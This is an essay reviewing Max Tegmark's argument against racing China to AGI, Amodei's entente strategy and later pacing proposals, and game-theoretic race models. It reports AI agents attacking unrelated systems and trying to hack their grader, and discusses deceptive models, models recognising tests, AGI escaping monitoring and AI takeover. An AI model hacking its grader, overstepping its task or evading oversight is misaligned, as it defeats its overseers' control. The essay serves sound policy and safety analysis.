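# Max Tegmark's "AGI Entente Delusion" and the case against racing China to AGI

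## The entente strategy and the case for it

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where his research group has worked on AI safety since 2017, and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. In October 2024 he posted an essay on the web forum LessWrong opposing the idea that the United States and its allies should reach advanced AI before China does, which was gaining support in American security, technology and AI safety circles. Tegmark (2024) argues in *The Hopium Wars* that this plan would not achieve its own goals. He expects companies to build human-level AI before anyone knows how to control it, so a race would end with both countries losing control to AI. He wants governments to encourage AI tools that people can control, and to hold back anything more dangerous until its makers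 can show that it is safe.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human, a definition Tegmark takes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at those tasks. Alignment means giving an AI system goals that agree with what people want. Control means keeping a system within limits that people set, whatever its goals. Either is possible without the other, since people might successfully confine a hostile system, and a well-meaning one might need no confining. Loss of control means that both have failed, so that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop them.

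### The plan

Tegmark attacks a plan that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay is mostly about the good AI could do. Amodei called the plan an "entente strategy" and cited a paper from RAND, an American policy research institute with long-standing ties to the US military. Tegmark credits the name to both Amodei and RAND, and adds that others privately call the plan "hegemony" or "crush China".

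In the strategy Amodei describes, democracies form a coalition and secure the supply chain for AI, above all the advanced chips that large models need. They scale quickly, training ever larger models on ever more computing power, while blocking or delaying their adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. If this works, the coalition gains a clear lead, which it uses to build military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. It also offers a share in the benefits of AI, the carrot, to any country that supports its effort to promote democracy. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accept, the holdouts become isolated, until they do better by taking the bargain than by facing a stronger opponent. Amodei hopes that democracies would then have the upper hand and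 keep it, a result he calls an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved.

On this account, the lead can be temporary because the coalition would use it to reach a lasting settlement. The plan therefore depends heavily on reaching "powerful AI" first, and Tegmark reads "scaling quickly" as code for racing to AGI. His reading seems fair, because a developer would pass AGI on the way to powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei again defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

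### Why its supporters want a lead

*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026, is also his fullest account of why it matters who gets powerful AI first. He fears a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. Today's autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to what most people will do. AI would remove that dependence. Amodei writes that a government could then have drone swarms large enough to follow every citizen, surveillance of a whole country's communications that picks out the disloyal, propaganda that adapts to one person over years, and better strategic advice than any human could give. The same tools would work abroad, and he compares a war between a state with such AI and a state without it to a war between humans and mice.

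Amodei is not confident that nuclear weapons would deter a conqueror. Powerful AI might locate missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A takeover by propaganda and surveillance might also never present a clear moment to retaliate. Defensive technology would help only a country whose own AI was about as good as the attacker's. If each generation of AI helps build the next, a modest lead could grow into one that no rival can close.

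A lead in AI may not bring military domination. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, compares AI to electricity, which took decades to change armed forces and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than eye-catching weapons. The newsletter's author accepts that self-improving AI might spread faster, but notes how much OpenAI had to reorganise its work before AI could write all the code for one product. Electricity is only one historical case, and it is more relevant to conquest than to repression at home. Amodei points out that the Chinese government already uses AI surveillance for repression, including against the Uyghurs.

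Amodei thinks that if the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would build powerful AI anyway. He argues that the method is simple, the potential gains are enormous, and nobody has a way to enforce a worldwide halt. In January he called the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable".

In his view, democracies can slow their rivals down. He estimates that China is several years behind the United States in making frontier chips in quantity, and expects the critical period for powerful AI to fall within those years. Denying China chips and chipmaking equipment would give the democracies a buffer, which they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. This part of the case for the entente addresses Tegmark's worry most directly, because it treats the lead as a safety measure. Only a developer far ahead of its rivals can stop to check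 its work without losing the lead. But this makes AI safer only if the lead is long enough for that work and the leader uses the time to do it.

Supporters of the strategy do not dismiss the risk of losing control of AI, as Tegmark acknowledges. He says that Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner agree that machines could take over but expect to keep control of them. Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher whose *Situational Awareness* (2024) argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. Amodei calls misalignment a real risk with "a measurable probability of happening", but denies that first principles make it inevitable or even probable. Much of the dispute is therefore about how this danger compares with that of lasting authoritarianism. A reader commenting under Tegmark's essay put Amodei's estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25%, and guessed that he gives lasting authoritarianism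 50 to 75% if nobody intervenes. These figures are secondhand and partly guesswork, but they show how someone could take the danger Tegmark describes seriously and still want to race.

Amodei does not trust democracies with the technology unconditionally either. He compares democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which sometimes attacks it. He would forbid them to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own people.

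### How Amodei's position moved

Anthropic took this case to Washington during 2025. In January, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the incoming Trump administration could establish a "historic advantage" for the free world (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025). After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models, Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones that could make frontier or near-frontier models. He concluded that export controls mattered more than before. In June, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, testified to Congress that AI reflects the society that builds it, and that AI from democracies would serve all of humanity better.

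In May 2026, Anthropic repeated that democracies must lead and said their advantage came from computing power that China could not match without American help. The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, as Cold War logic, in which an alliance of democracies would use supply chains and export controls to shut out autocracies.

In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. Two things had persuaded him. Since about that summer, AI had been speeding up the development of further AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months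 a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

His plan has three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

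This is less of a reversal than it looks. The January essay had already allowed for a "slight moderation" of pace, using some of the lead over China, and had said that much stronger action should wait for stronger evidence of concrete danger. By September Amodei thought he had such evidence. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports that Amodei would still let the democracies slow down only by the amount that American companies are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, since beyond that point the Chinese projects could overtake them. He also kept the chip restrictions. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", and reports that he wanted action against smuggling and against remote use of data centres abroad.

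The larger change is that Amodei now believes even another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Tegmark's institute had called for a pause in 2023, and Amodei still thinks that made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about aligning dangerous models from the weak ones of the day. He has also become more willing to deal with Beijing. In January he had said he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, and saw some chance of it only in narrow areas such as biological weapons.

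On 30 November he moved from appeals to legislative proposals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Companies would have to assess each new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test it. The government could block a release, or even an internal training run, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The speed limit is a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days and has delayed its next model's pretraining, the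 first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

Amodei still cites China, but now treats it as less of a reason to limit caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises him as holding that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other means of restraining China, for which he backs three bills. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. He adds in a parenthesis that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe safe AI was not possible. Tegmark's view is close to that, since he believes that on the present path nobody will know how to make AGI safe in time.

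### Objections from both directions

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei never says what a lead would consist of. A country could be ahead in model benchmarks and behind in robotics, manufacturing or the use of AI in its institutions, and a lead matters militarily only if it creates a specific gap that the other side cannot counter. Bauschard also says Amodei contradicts himself by describing AI in general as something that may escape human control, but AI in China as an obedient tool of the state.

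The charge is partly unfair. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks too, and could dominate democracies militarily "even if they avoid those risks". In the same passage, however, he credits American companies with "carefully preventing" such risks, even though an American company's runaway agents had helped prompt the essay. If control is as hard as that incident suggests, a Chinese lead is dangerous largely for the same reason as an American lead, and Beijing has cause to fear both.

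Drawing on a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, Bauschard also worries that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt the American effort, before the advantage became permanent. In that case, a bigger American lead would provide more time but also give China a stronger motive to act early.

Other critics think Amodei is conceding too much. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sees two ways to win: reach superintelligence first, or supply the open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, that the rest of the world builds on. He thinks the slowdown endangers both, and that China already leads in open-weight models; people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. His point about open models has some merit, since nobody can recall a model that strangers have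 copied, and it would hold at any speed of development. His argument about superintelligence assumes that whoever builds it first gets to use it, which Tegmark denies. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry likened the plan to a Cold War script, so Beijing did not treat it as a gift.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to the source of the proposal in the September essay, which the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had welcomed. He asks whether an industry should police itself, particularly at the suggestion of a company that is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. Part 2 addresses some of this concern by calling for binding law.

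It is harder to establish how much time the American lead provides and how much the safety work needs. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American advantage is larger than the few months by which its models are ahead. The United States has about nine times China's computing power for AI, and as AI takes over more of the research, more computing power will mean more AI researchers and more experiments. Parrack considers ways this advantage could fail, such as China pooling its chips while American companies keep theirs apart, or export controls breaking down.

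Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that any such lead is enough (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. In his group's forecasting model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to an AI model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14 days, kept up throughout, would delay it by about two weeks, and the postponed pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These are medians of wide distributions, but they are small compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince Beijing that Washington is serious, and then negotiate.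 If China proved determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

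## Tegmark's argument that nobody can win the race

Lifland's fallback, like the entente strategy, assumes that whoever reaches AGI first has won something. Tegmark denies this. In an arms race, as he uses the term in *The Hopium Wars*, the winner ends up better off than the loser. In a suicide race, both sides lose massively if either of them crosses the finish line. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race, for four reasons:

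1. If the West races to AGI, China will race too.
2. Once both are racing, both will cut corners on safety.
3. AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to align or control it.
4. An AGI that nobody can align or control will take power from everyone, including the country that built it.

If AGI's makers cannot control it and it takes power from them, building it is a disaster even for a country with no rivals. The entente strategy in particular would make that disaster more likely because China would react to it and developers would cut corners.

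Tegmark gives little support for his claim that a Western race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one. A commenter asked whether there was any reason to think China would hold back if the West did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, defend the weaker claim that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so a US sprint might start the race.

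The claim about safety is easier to accept, since a country that fears coming second has a reason to move people and money from work on control to work on capability. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) build this incentive into their model of the race in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND. But they note that haste could backfire if minor accidents caused a public backlash that slowed development.

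Tegmark bases his claim that uncontrolled AGI would take over on Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that we should expect them to take control. Tegmark interprets Turing as describing something more like a new and smarter species than a new technology. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from their opponents' assumptions. People who want to race to superintelligence believe it would overwhelm any army on earth. If so, it could also overwhelm the army of the country that built it. It would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to catch up or intervene, which would also leave the least time to work out how to control it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their argument applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage,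 but that includes most of those who think the race is worth winning.

### Why he expects AGI before control

Tegmark says his argument does not depend on when AGI arrives, only on whether it arrives before people know how to control it. He thinks capability has come faster than researchers expected and control more slowly, because building thinking machines did not require understanding brains, much as people built aeroplanes before they could build mechanical birds.

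Tegmark argues that most of what companies call alignment trains language models not to say bad things, when it should train them not to have bad goals. He compares the current approach to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. Tests that look only at outputs would not distinguish a model that has bad goals but says nothing bad from a model with good goals. Researchers cannot yet measure a language model's goals, or even define them well. Tegmark's use of "goals" does not depend on whether a model is conscious, just as someone running from a heat-seeking missile does not care whether the missile is.

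He also cites research on AI systems that deceive. A commenter called Noosphere89 thought that only two of the examples supported the point. In two others, the developers had not tried to prevent deception, and the tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 measured what the model could do rather than what it was inclined to do. This objection weakens the evidence that models were already deceptive in 2024, but it doesn't help anyone distinguish a model that has good goals from one that only behaves well.

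Tegmark expected the first AGI to be a hybrid, in which a language model works with long-term memory, code compilers, databases and other tools, and each result comes from many calls to several systems. Aligning the language model would not determine how the whole system behaves, and he considered research on that question too primitive to call a field. One commenter thought hybrids might be easier to control, because people can watch the connections between the parts. A monitor could check all the code the system sends to its compiler and everything it writes to memory. The commenter expected a superintelligence to escape this monitoring, but did not expect an AGI to do so.

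### The challenge to publish a plan

Tegmark complained that the leading companies spent far less on control than on capability, and that safety staff had been resigning over it. He challenged anyone who disagreed with him to cite or publish a plan for aligning or controlling a hybrid AGI. If a company claimed to be keeping such a plan from competitors, he would call that a lie, since a company that lost the race would be better off if the winner could control its AGI.

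This last step is hasty. One of the people who answered the challenge had held back details because explaining how to align an AI agent involves explaining how to build one, which might speed up the race. A company could keep quiet for the same reason.

The commenters offered several plans:

- Noosphere89 proposed creating large synthetic datasets that show human values, and training the AI on them before or while it becomes capable, so that it never has the chance to fool its evaluators first. The data could go directly into training or define an explicit reward.
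- Another commenter, who worked on alignment full time, proposed building a review step into AI agents. Before any action with major consequences, the agent would think through the likely outcomes and compare them with its goals and a written set of ethical principles. Its software would keep reminding it that it is a helpful, cautious assistant. Developers would first aim for an AI below human level that follows instructions, then use it to help align its successors.
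- A commenter called Bogdan pointed to sketches that others had already published, including a checklist of what success at AI safety would involve and a case for making sure that powerful AIs are under control.

Tegmark replied to Noosphere89 that the plan contained no theorems, no proofs and no numerical limit on the risk. He found this more worrying because a superhuman mind might search for weaknesses in its own safeguards. He added that talented people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, had worked for many years on keeping an AI aligned as it improves itself, and had not finished. Noosphere89 thought proof was unnecessary, and also out of reach because it would require ruling out every indirect effect a system could have on the world, and preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards. The person who proposed the agent plan conceded that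 a plan is only the start of a case for safety, and would ban the launch of such systems until people had tested the methods in closed environments.

Plans did exist, but nobody could say how likely they were to work. Tegmark's informed judgement was that control was "highly unlikely" to arrive in time. Whether the race is suicidal depends on just how unlikely that is.

### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers and comes from neither Tegmark nor his critics. Two countries each choose to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. A country that wins with controlled AGI gets +40, and its rival gets −60. If control is lost, each gets −100. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. For now, the chance of loss of control is the same whether one country races or two.

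With a 10% chance of loss of control, a country in a two-way race can expect 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−60)) = −19. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| Chance of loss of control | Both hold back | Both race | You race alone | Rival races alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −19 | +26 | −64 |
| 50% | 0 | −55 | −30 | −80 |
| 100% | 0 | −100 | −100 | −100 |

At 10%, racing is better whatever the rival does. Racing brings +26 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −19 instead of −64 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get −19, though both would get 0 if they both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it as a central tenet of the case for racing.

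At 50%, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, since racing alone brings −30. But a country that expects its rival to race should race, since −55 is better than −80. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and both countries prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a coordination game, and Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma. At 100%, neither country gains by racing, whatever its rival does. This is the only case that fully matches Tegmark's description of the race, in which both sides lose if either one finishes.

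The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when the risk of catastrophe reaches about 29%. That threshold is the value of winning (40) divided by the sum of that value and the harm of catastrophe (100). *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, uses nearly the same model and gets the same formula. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% risk is enough to make mutual restraint stable. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The post was a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence cannot work with AGI unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. Ash wrote that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building AGI already amounts to using it. In the post's model, a threshold of 50% is right only if victory is as good as catastrophe is bad. Some leaders may value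 victory that highly. A reader of the post pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could see victory as the difference between dying and living more or less for ever.

Abraham and colleagues find a similar change in a model where somebody always builds AGI and countries choose only how fast to build it. Accelerating creates a shared cost, *c*. Being first is worth *A* and being second is worth *B*. A country that keeps its normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a coordination game if it is less. So even countries that intend to build AGI eventually could have a selfish reason to go slowly together.

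Companies and governments are racing, but that does not show which game they are in. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities competing to drag wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that an enemy will get a better one. The horses might contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city cannot tell which by watching other cities pull hard. It is also unclear what the winner would gain. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* challenges supporters of a race to say what good it does to reach AGI a year or two before China and then stand by while China catches up.

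### If the rival races anyway

A high risk does not by itself make racing irrational, and this was the main objection in the comments. One commenter argued that if the United States is confident that China will pursue AGI regardless, racing could be its best option even if an AI takeover is highly likely. In the worked example, at a risk of 50%, the payoff is −55 for joining a rival's race and −80 for staying out. At 90% the figures are −91 and −96, so racing is still slightly better. The catastrophe is equally likely either way, so the choice affects only who gets to use the AGI if humans keep control of it.

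Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives the same cancellation in a more general model of two players deciding when to deploy AGI in a race already under way. The size of the catastrophe does not affect their timing, because both would suffer it. In the model, rational players sometimes deploy despite an expected loss. Tan calls the conditions in which they do so the "suicide region", which grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. He also expects smaller disasters to deter nobody, because the winner would still take everything.

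Katzke and Futerman describe a simpler case. Suppose the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build it instead, and American leaders regard a Chinese victory as no better than extinction. They will go ahead, since they prefer a 10% chance of the worst outcome to a 20% chance. Katzke and Futerman still think cooperation is possible, because both countries would prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

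The cancellation fails if joining the race makes catastrophe more likely. Suppose a rival racing alone has a 50% chance of losing control, so that staying out is worth −80. If both race at a risk *r*, each can expect −10 − 90*r*, which is worse than −80 only when *r* is above about 78%. Staying out therefore makes sense only if joining adds more than about 28 percentage points of risk. If the rival alone carries a 90% risk, however, joining has to raise it only to about 96%. Tegmark's case thus depends heavily on his claim that racers cut corners, but he gives that claim only one clause and does not estimate how much risk a second racer would add. A second developer might add some risk even without haste, if the loser's AI could also escape. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that restraint would then be the only stable outcome across the upper range of risks.

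A country might also hold back and still win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has two authors at Tegmark's institute, models this possibility. In the model, a country that pauses is less likely to reach superintelligence first, but the result is safe if it does, while a win by racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. If two countries are evenly matched, get nothing for coming second, and face little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. For a country to pause while its rival races, catastrophe must be nearly nine times as bad. When the countries are unequal, under some conditions the leader pauses and the country behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake, which is roughly what American critics of a slowdown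 fear.

### Tegmark's appeal to self-interest

A commenter called Akash asked Tegmark whether he would support the entente strategy if it became clear that China would never cooperate. Tegmark replied that the American government and the Chinese Communist Party each have a reason to prevent AGI at home even without cooperation, because an uncontrollable AGI would take power from whichever of them had allowed it. He thinks they have not done so because their leaders do not yet understand these incentives, and he blames this on a well-funded disinformation campaign like those for tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol. Once both had prevented AGI at home, they would share an interest in preventing it everywhere else.

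This argument is correct if loss of control is certain. As another commenter put it, leaders who believed that building superintelligence would kill them would stop building it regardless of what China did. If the chance of losing control is 50%, the argument is not enough, because each country holds back only if it expects the other to.

Both countries also have to see the danger. Suppose American leaders put the risk at 50% and Chinese leaders put it at 10%. The Chinese then see a prisoner's dilemma and race whatever the Americans do. Knowing this, the Americans do better by racing too, though they would have held back against a rival who shared their fears. Tegmark's reply therefore assumes either that both sets of leaders come to think disaster is nearly certain, or that both think it is likely and each knows that the other does. One commenter accepted that his argument would work if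 everyone knew that AGI was very probably uncontrollable, but said this only led back to the old dispute about how dangerous AGI is.

The formal models are little help here. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, and conclude that cooperation needs common knowledge of the danger and ways to verify restraint. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control as fixed, and leave differing beliefs to future work. They argue that the perceived harm has been rising since 2023, citing statements by researchers, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. But most of the polling is American and doesn't measure what Chinese leaders believe.

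Fear of AGI could even speed up a race. One commenter pointed out that some developers expect to study a dangerous AGI safely in a sealed laboratory. The more dangerous they think AGI is, the more they will want to examine one before their enemies have it, unless someone convinces them that it would escape from the laboratory.

### Permanent dictatorship or extinction

Noosphere89 thought the dispute depended on whether loss of control is more dangerous than permanent authoritarianism. Another commenter suggested that the two sides may disagree less than this implies. A permanent human dictatorship requires humans to stay in control of AI, so both sides could agree that dictatorship is likely if humans keep control, and disagree only about whether they will.

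Tegmark answered that even someone who thinks dictatorship far more probable would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it, and that the same is true for China. He expects both countries to build ever more powerful AI that they can control, while nuclear deterrence keeps either from trying to conquer the other. But the surveillance and propaganda that Amodei fears require only controllable AI, and Tegmark does not show that deterrence would survive such AI.

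Suppose, in the worked example, that a rival's victory is as bad as loss of control, at −100. Joining a rival's race is then better than staying out, however much risk joining adds, unless loss of control is certain. The point at which mutual restraint becomes stable is still 29%, because it doesn't depend on how bad losing is. Fear of a Chinese dictatorship is therefore a strong reason to join a race that China is already running, but not a reason to start one if China would have held back.

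Winning might not save democracy either. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A race would also force them to build it quickly and in secret, without public oversight. Like Bauschard, Katzke and Futerman think a rival facing permanent defeat might attack first. If spies could steal the technology, the rival might keep pace instead, but that would erase the lead. Any of these problems would make victory worth less. If victory is worth +20 instead of +40 in the worked example, mutual restraint becomes stable at a risk of about 17%.

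## Tool AI and national safety standards as the alternative

Tegmark thinks a country can get most of the benefits of AGI without building it, by using tool AI instead. *The Hopium Wars* defines tool AI as any AI that people can control and that helps them achieve particular goals. Work on tool AI had just won a Nobel Prize, he writes, and the technology could also reduce road deaths, speed up energy research and personalize education. He counts today's military AI as tool AI too, because commanders do not want to lose control of their technology.

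### From national rules to a détente

Each country would develop these tools at full speed under its own binding safety standards. The standards would come in tiers, like those for other products, which range from almost no rules for hammers to strict ones for fentanyl. A company would have to show that its product met the standard before releasing it, as drug makers do for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Tegmark points out that countries regulate drugs and aircraft out of self-interest. He thinks the United States has no such standards for AI mainly because the technology is new.

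AGI would fail national safety standards for now, since nobody knows how to control it. Companies could not release it, just as they cannot sell a drug that the FDA has not approved. Safety rules for extremely dangerous work, such as bioengineering that could cause a pandemic, cover development as well as sale, and Tegmark puts potentially uncontrollable AGI in the same category. The standards would also give companies a reason to spend more on control, since a company that learned to control AGI could make a great deal of money from it.

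International agreement comes last in Tegmark's proposal. Once countries had rules for drugs and aircraft, their regulators began to share information and align their requirements, partly to help exporters win approval abroad. Tegmark expects the same with AI, resulting in what he calls a détente. The United States and China would each bar uncontrollable AGI at home, then press other countries to do the same so that no company could escape the rules by moving somewhere with a weak or corrupt government.

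He also claims that this would enrich both countries by a much greater factor than if one of them dominated the whole planet. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so taking all of it would make the country about four times as rich. To match that, tool AI would have to raise output fourfold, which takes 20 years at about 7% growth a year. Rich countries grow much more slowly today, but that rate is not absurd if AI tools are as good as Tegmark expects. The comparison leaves out fear, which drives much of the case for the entente. A government that fears its rival will take little comfort from growth if the rival grows just as fast.

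### How safe AGI would have to be

Tegmark wants the makers of AGI to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, which is a demonstrated upper limit on the probability of a stated harm. As precedents, he cites jet engines, which fail at a rate below 0.0001% per hour, and nuclear reactors, which have a meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year.

Some estimates for AI are far higher. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity in the next decade at more than 10%, according to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance is about 1% a year, roughly 10,000 times the reactor figure. Hinton's number is a personal judgement about AI as a whole, while the reactor figure is an engineering estimate for a single plant. But even if his estimate were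 a hundred times too high, the risk would be about 100 times the reactor limit.

The jet engine is a less helpful precedent. An engine that just met Tegmark's limit and ran all year (8,760 hours) would have about a 0.9% chance of failing, close to the 1% for AI. Passengers accept this because an airliner can land on its other engine. A safety limit therefore has to depend on how bad the failure would be, and a limit for human extinction should be much stricter than one for a meltdown.

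Tegmark's reactor figure is also lower than the industry's historical meltdown rate. At least five commercial power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). That is about 0.025% per reactor-year, or 250 times his figure. Newer designs may well be safer, but a calculated risk covers only the accidents engineers thought of.

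It is also unclear how anyone would demonstrate such a limit for AI. A commenter on Tegmark's essay compared giving an AI a reliability score to giving your uncle an honesty coefficient. Drug companies demonstrate their limits with trials. If a system gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. An AI company could run that many, but the result holds only if the tests resemble real use, and a model that behaved well because it recognised the tests would pass them all. Reactor engineers cannot run millions of meltdown tests, so they calculate how parts might fail and in what combinations, but nobody can yet do this for a language model.

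Mathematical proof would avoid the problem of sampling. According to another commenter, even a paper that Tegmark wrote with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed proofs only for the equipment an AGI might use, such as a laboratory machine that refuses to make harmful compounds, not for the AGI itself. Commenters doubted that even this would work, because someone would first have to define "harmful" for the whole of biology. They were more hopeful about software, where a rule such as "only people with these keys may enter" is easy to state. Locks are much simpler than AGI, but two researchers, Ben Goldhaber and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, still have a bet on whether formal proof can produce three that nobody can open illegitimately. The bet resolves in 2027.

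Noosphere89, who had answered Tegmark's challenge to publish a plan, said he might support a rule requiring developers to estimate less than a 1% chance that their AI would end the world. Developers could meet that rule today with an estimate that nobody could check. The rule would also be 10,000 times looser than the reactor limit, even if a company released only one model a year.

### What counts as a tool

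A commenter named Gordon asked Tegmark about long-standing arguments that tool AI is no safer than other AI, because it might still seek power or do great harm under human control. Tegmark replied that he had defined tool AI as controllable, so an AI without a quantitative guarantee would not meet the standard and nobody could release it. Companies would bear the burden of proof. For tools that people can control but could misuse, he pointed to the rules on who may buy plastic explosives.

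Gordon thought this made the term confusing. Most people would take "tool AI" to mean something like a hammer, which does nothing unless someone uses it, but Tegmark's definition includes agents that work on their own, as long as people can control them in some unspecified sense. The strategy then amounts to "build AI safely", without the details needed to act on it. Another commenter said that it is easy to show control over a narrow system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but not over an assistant that manages someone's daily affairs, where the old disagreement about AI risk would start again.

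The objection is right that the definition does not separate safe systems from unsafe ones. But the FDA needs a test and the power to refuse drugs that fail it, not a definition that identifies safe drugs in advance. Tegmark's plan has the same structure, but it lacks the test.

Other definitions of a tool are easier to apply. One commenter suggested that a tool is a program that answers a question from the data it already has, without looking for more, and then shuts down. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) denies that AGI is inevitable and proposes a way to prevent it. In the longer essay that includes this chapter, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and, like Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, treats AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system lacking one of these could therefore still count as a tool, and a regulator could at least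 begin to check for autonomy.

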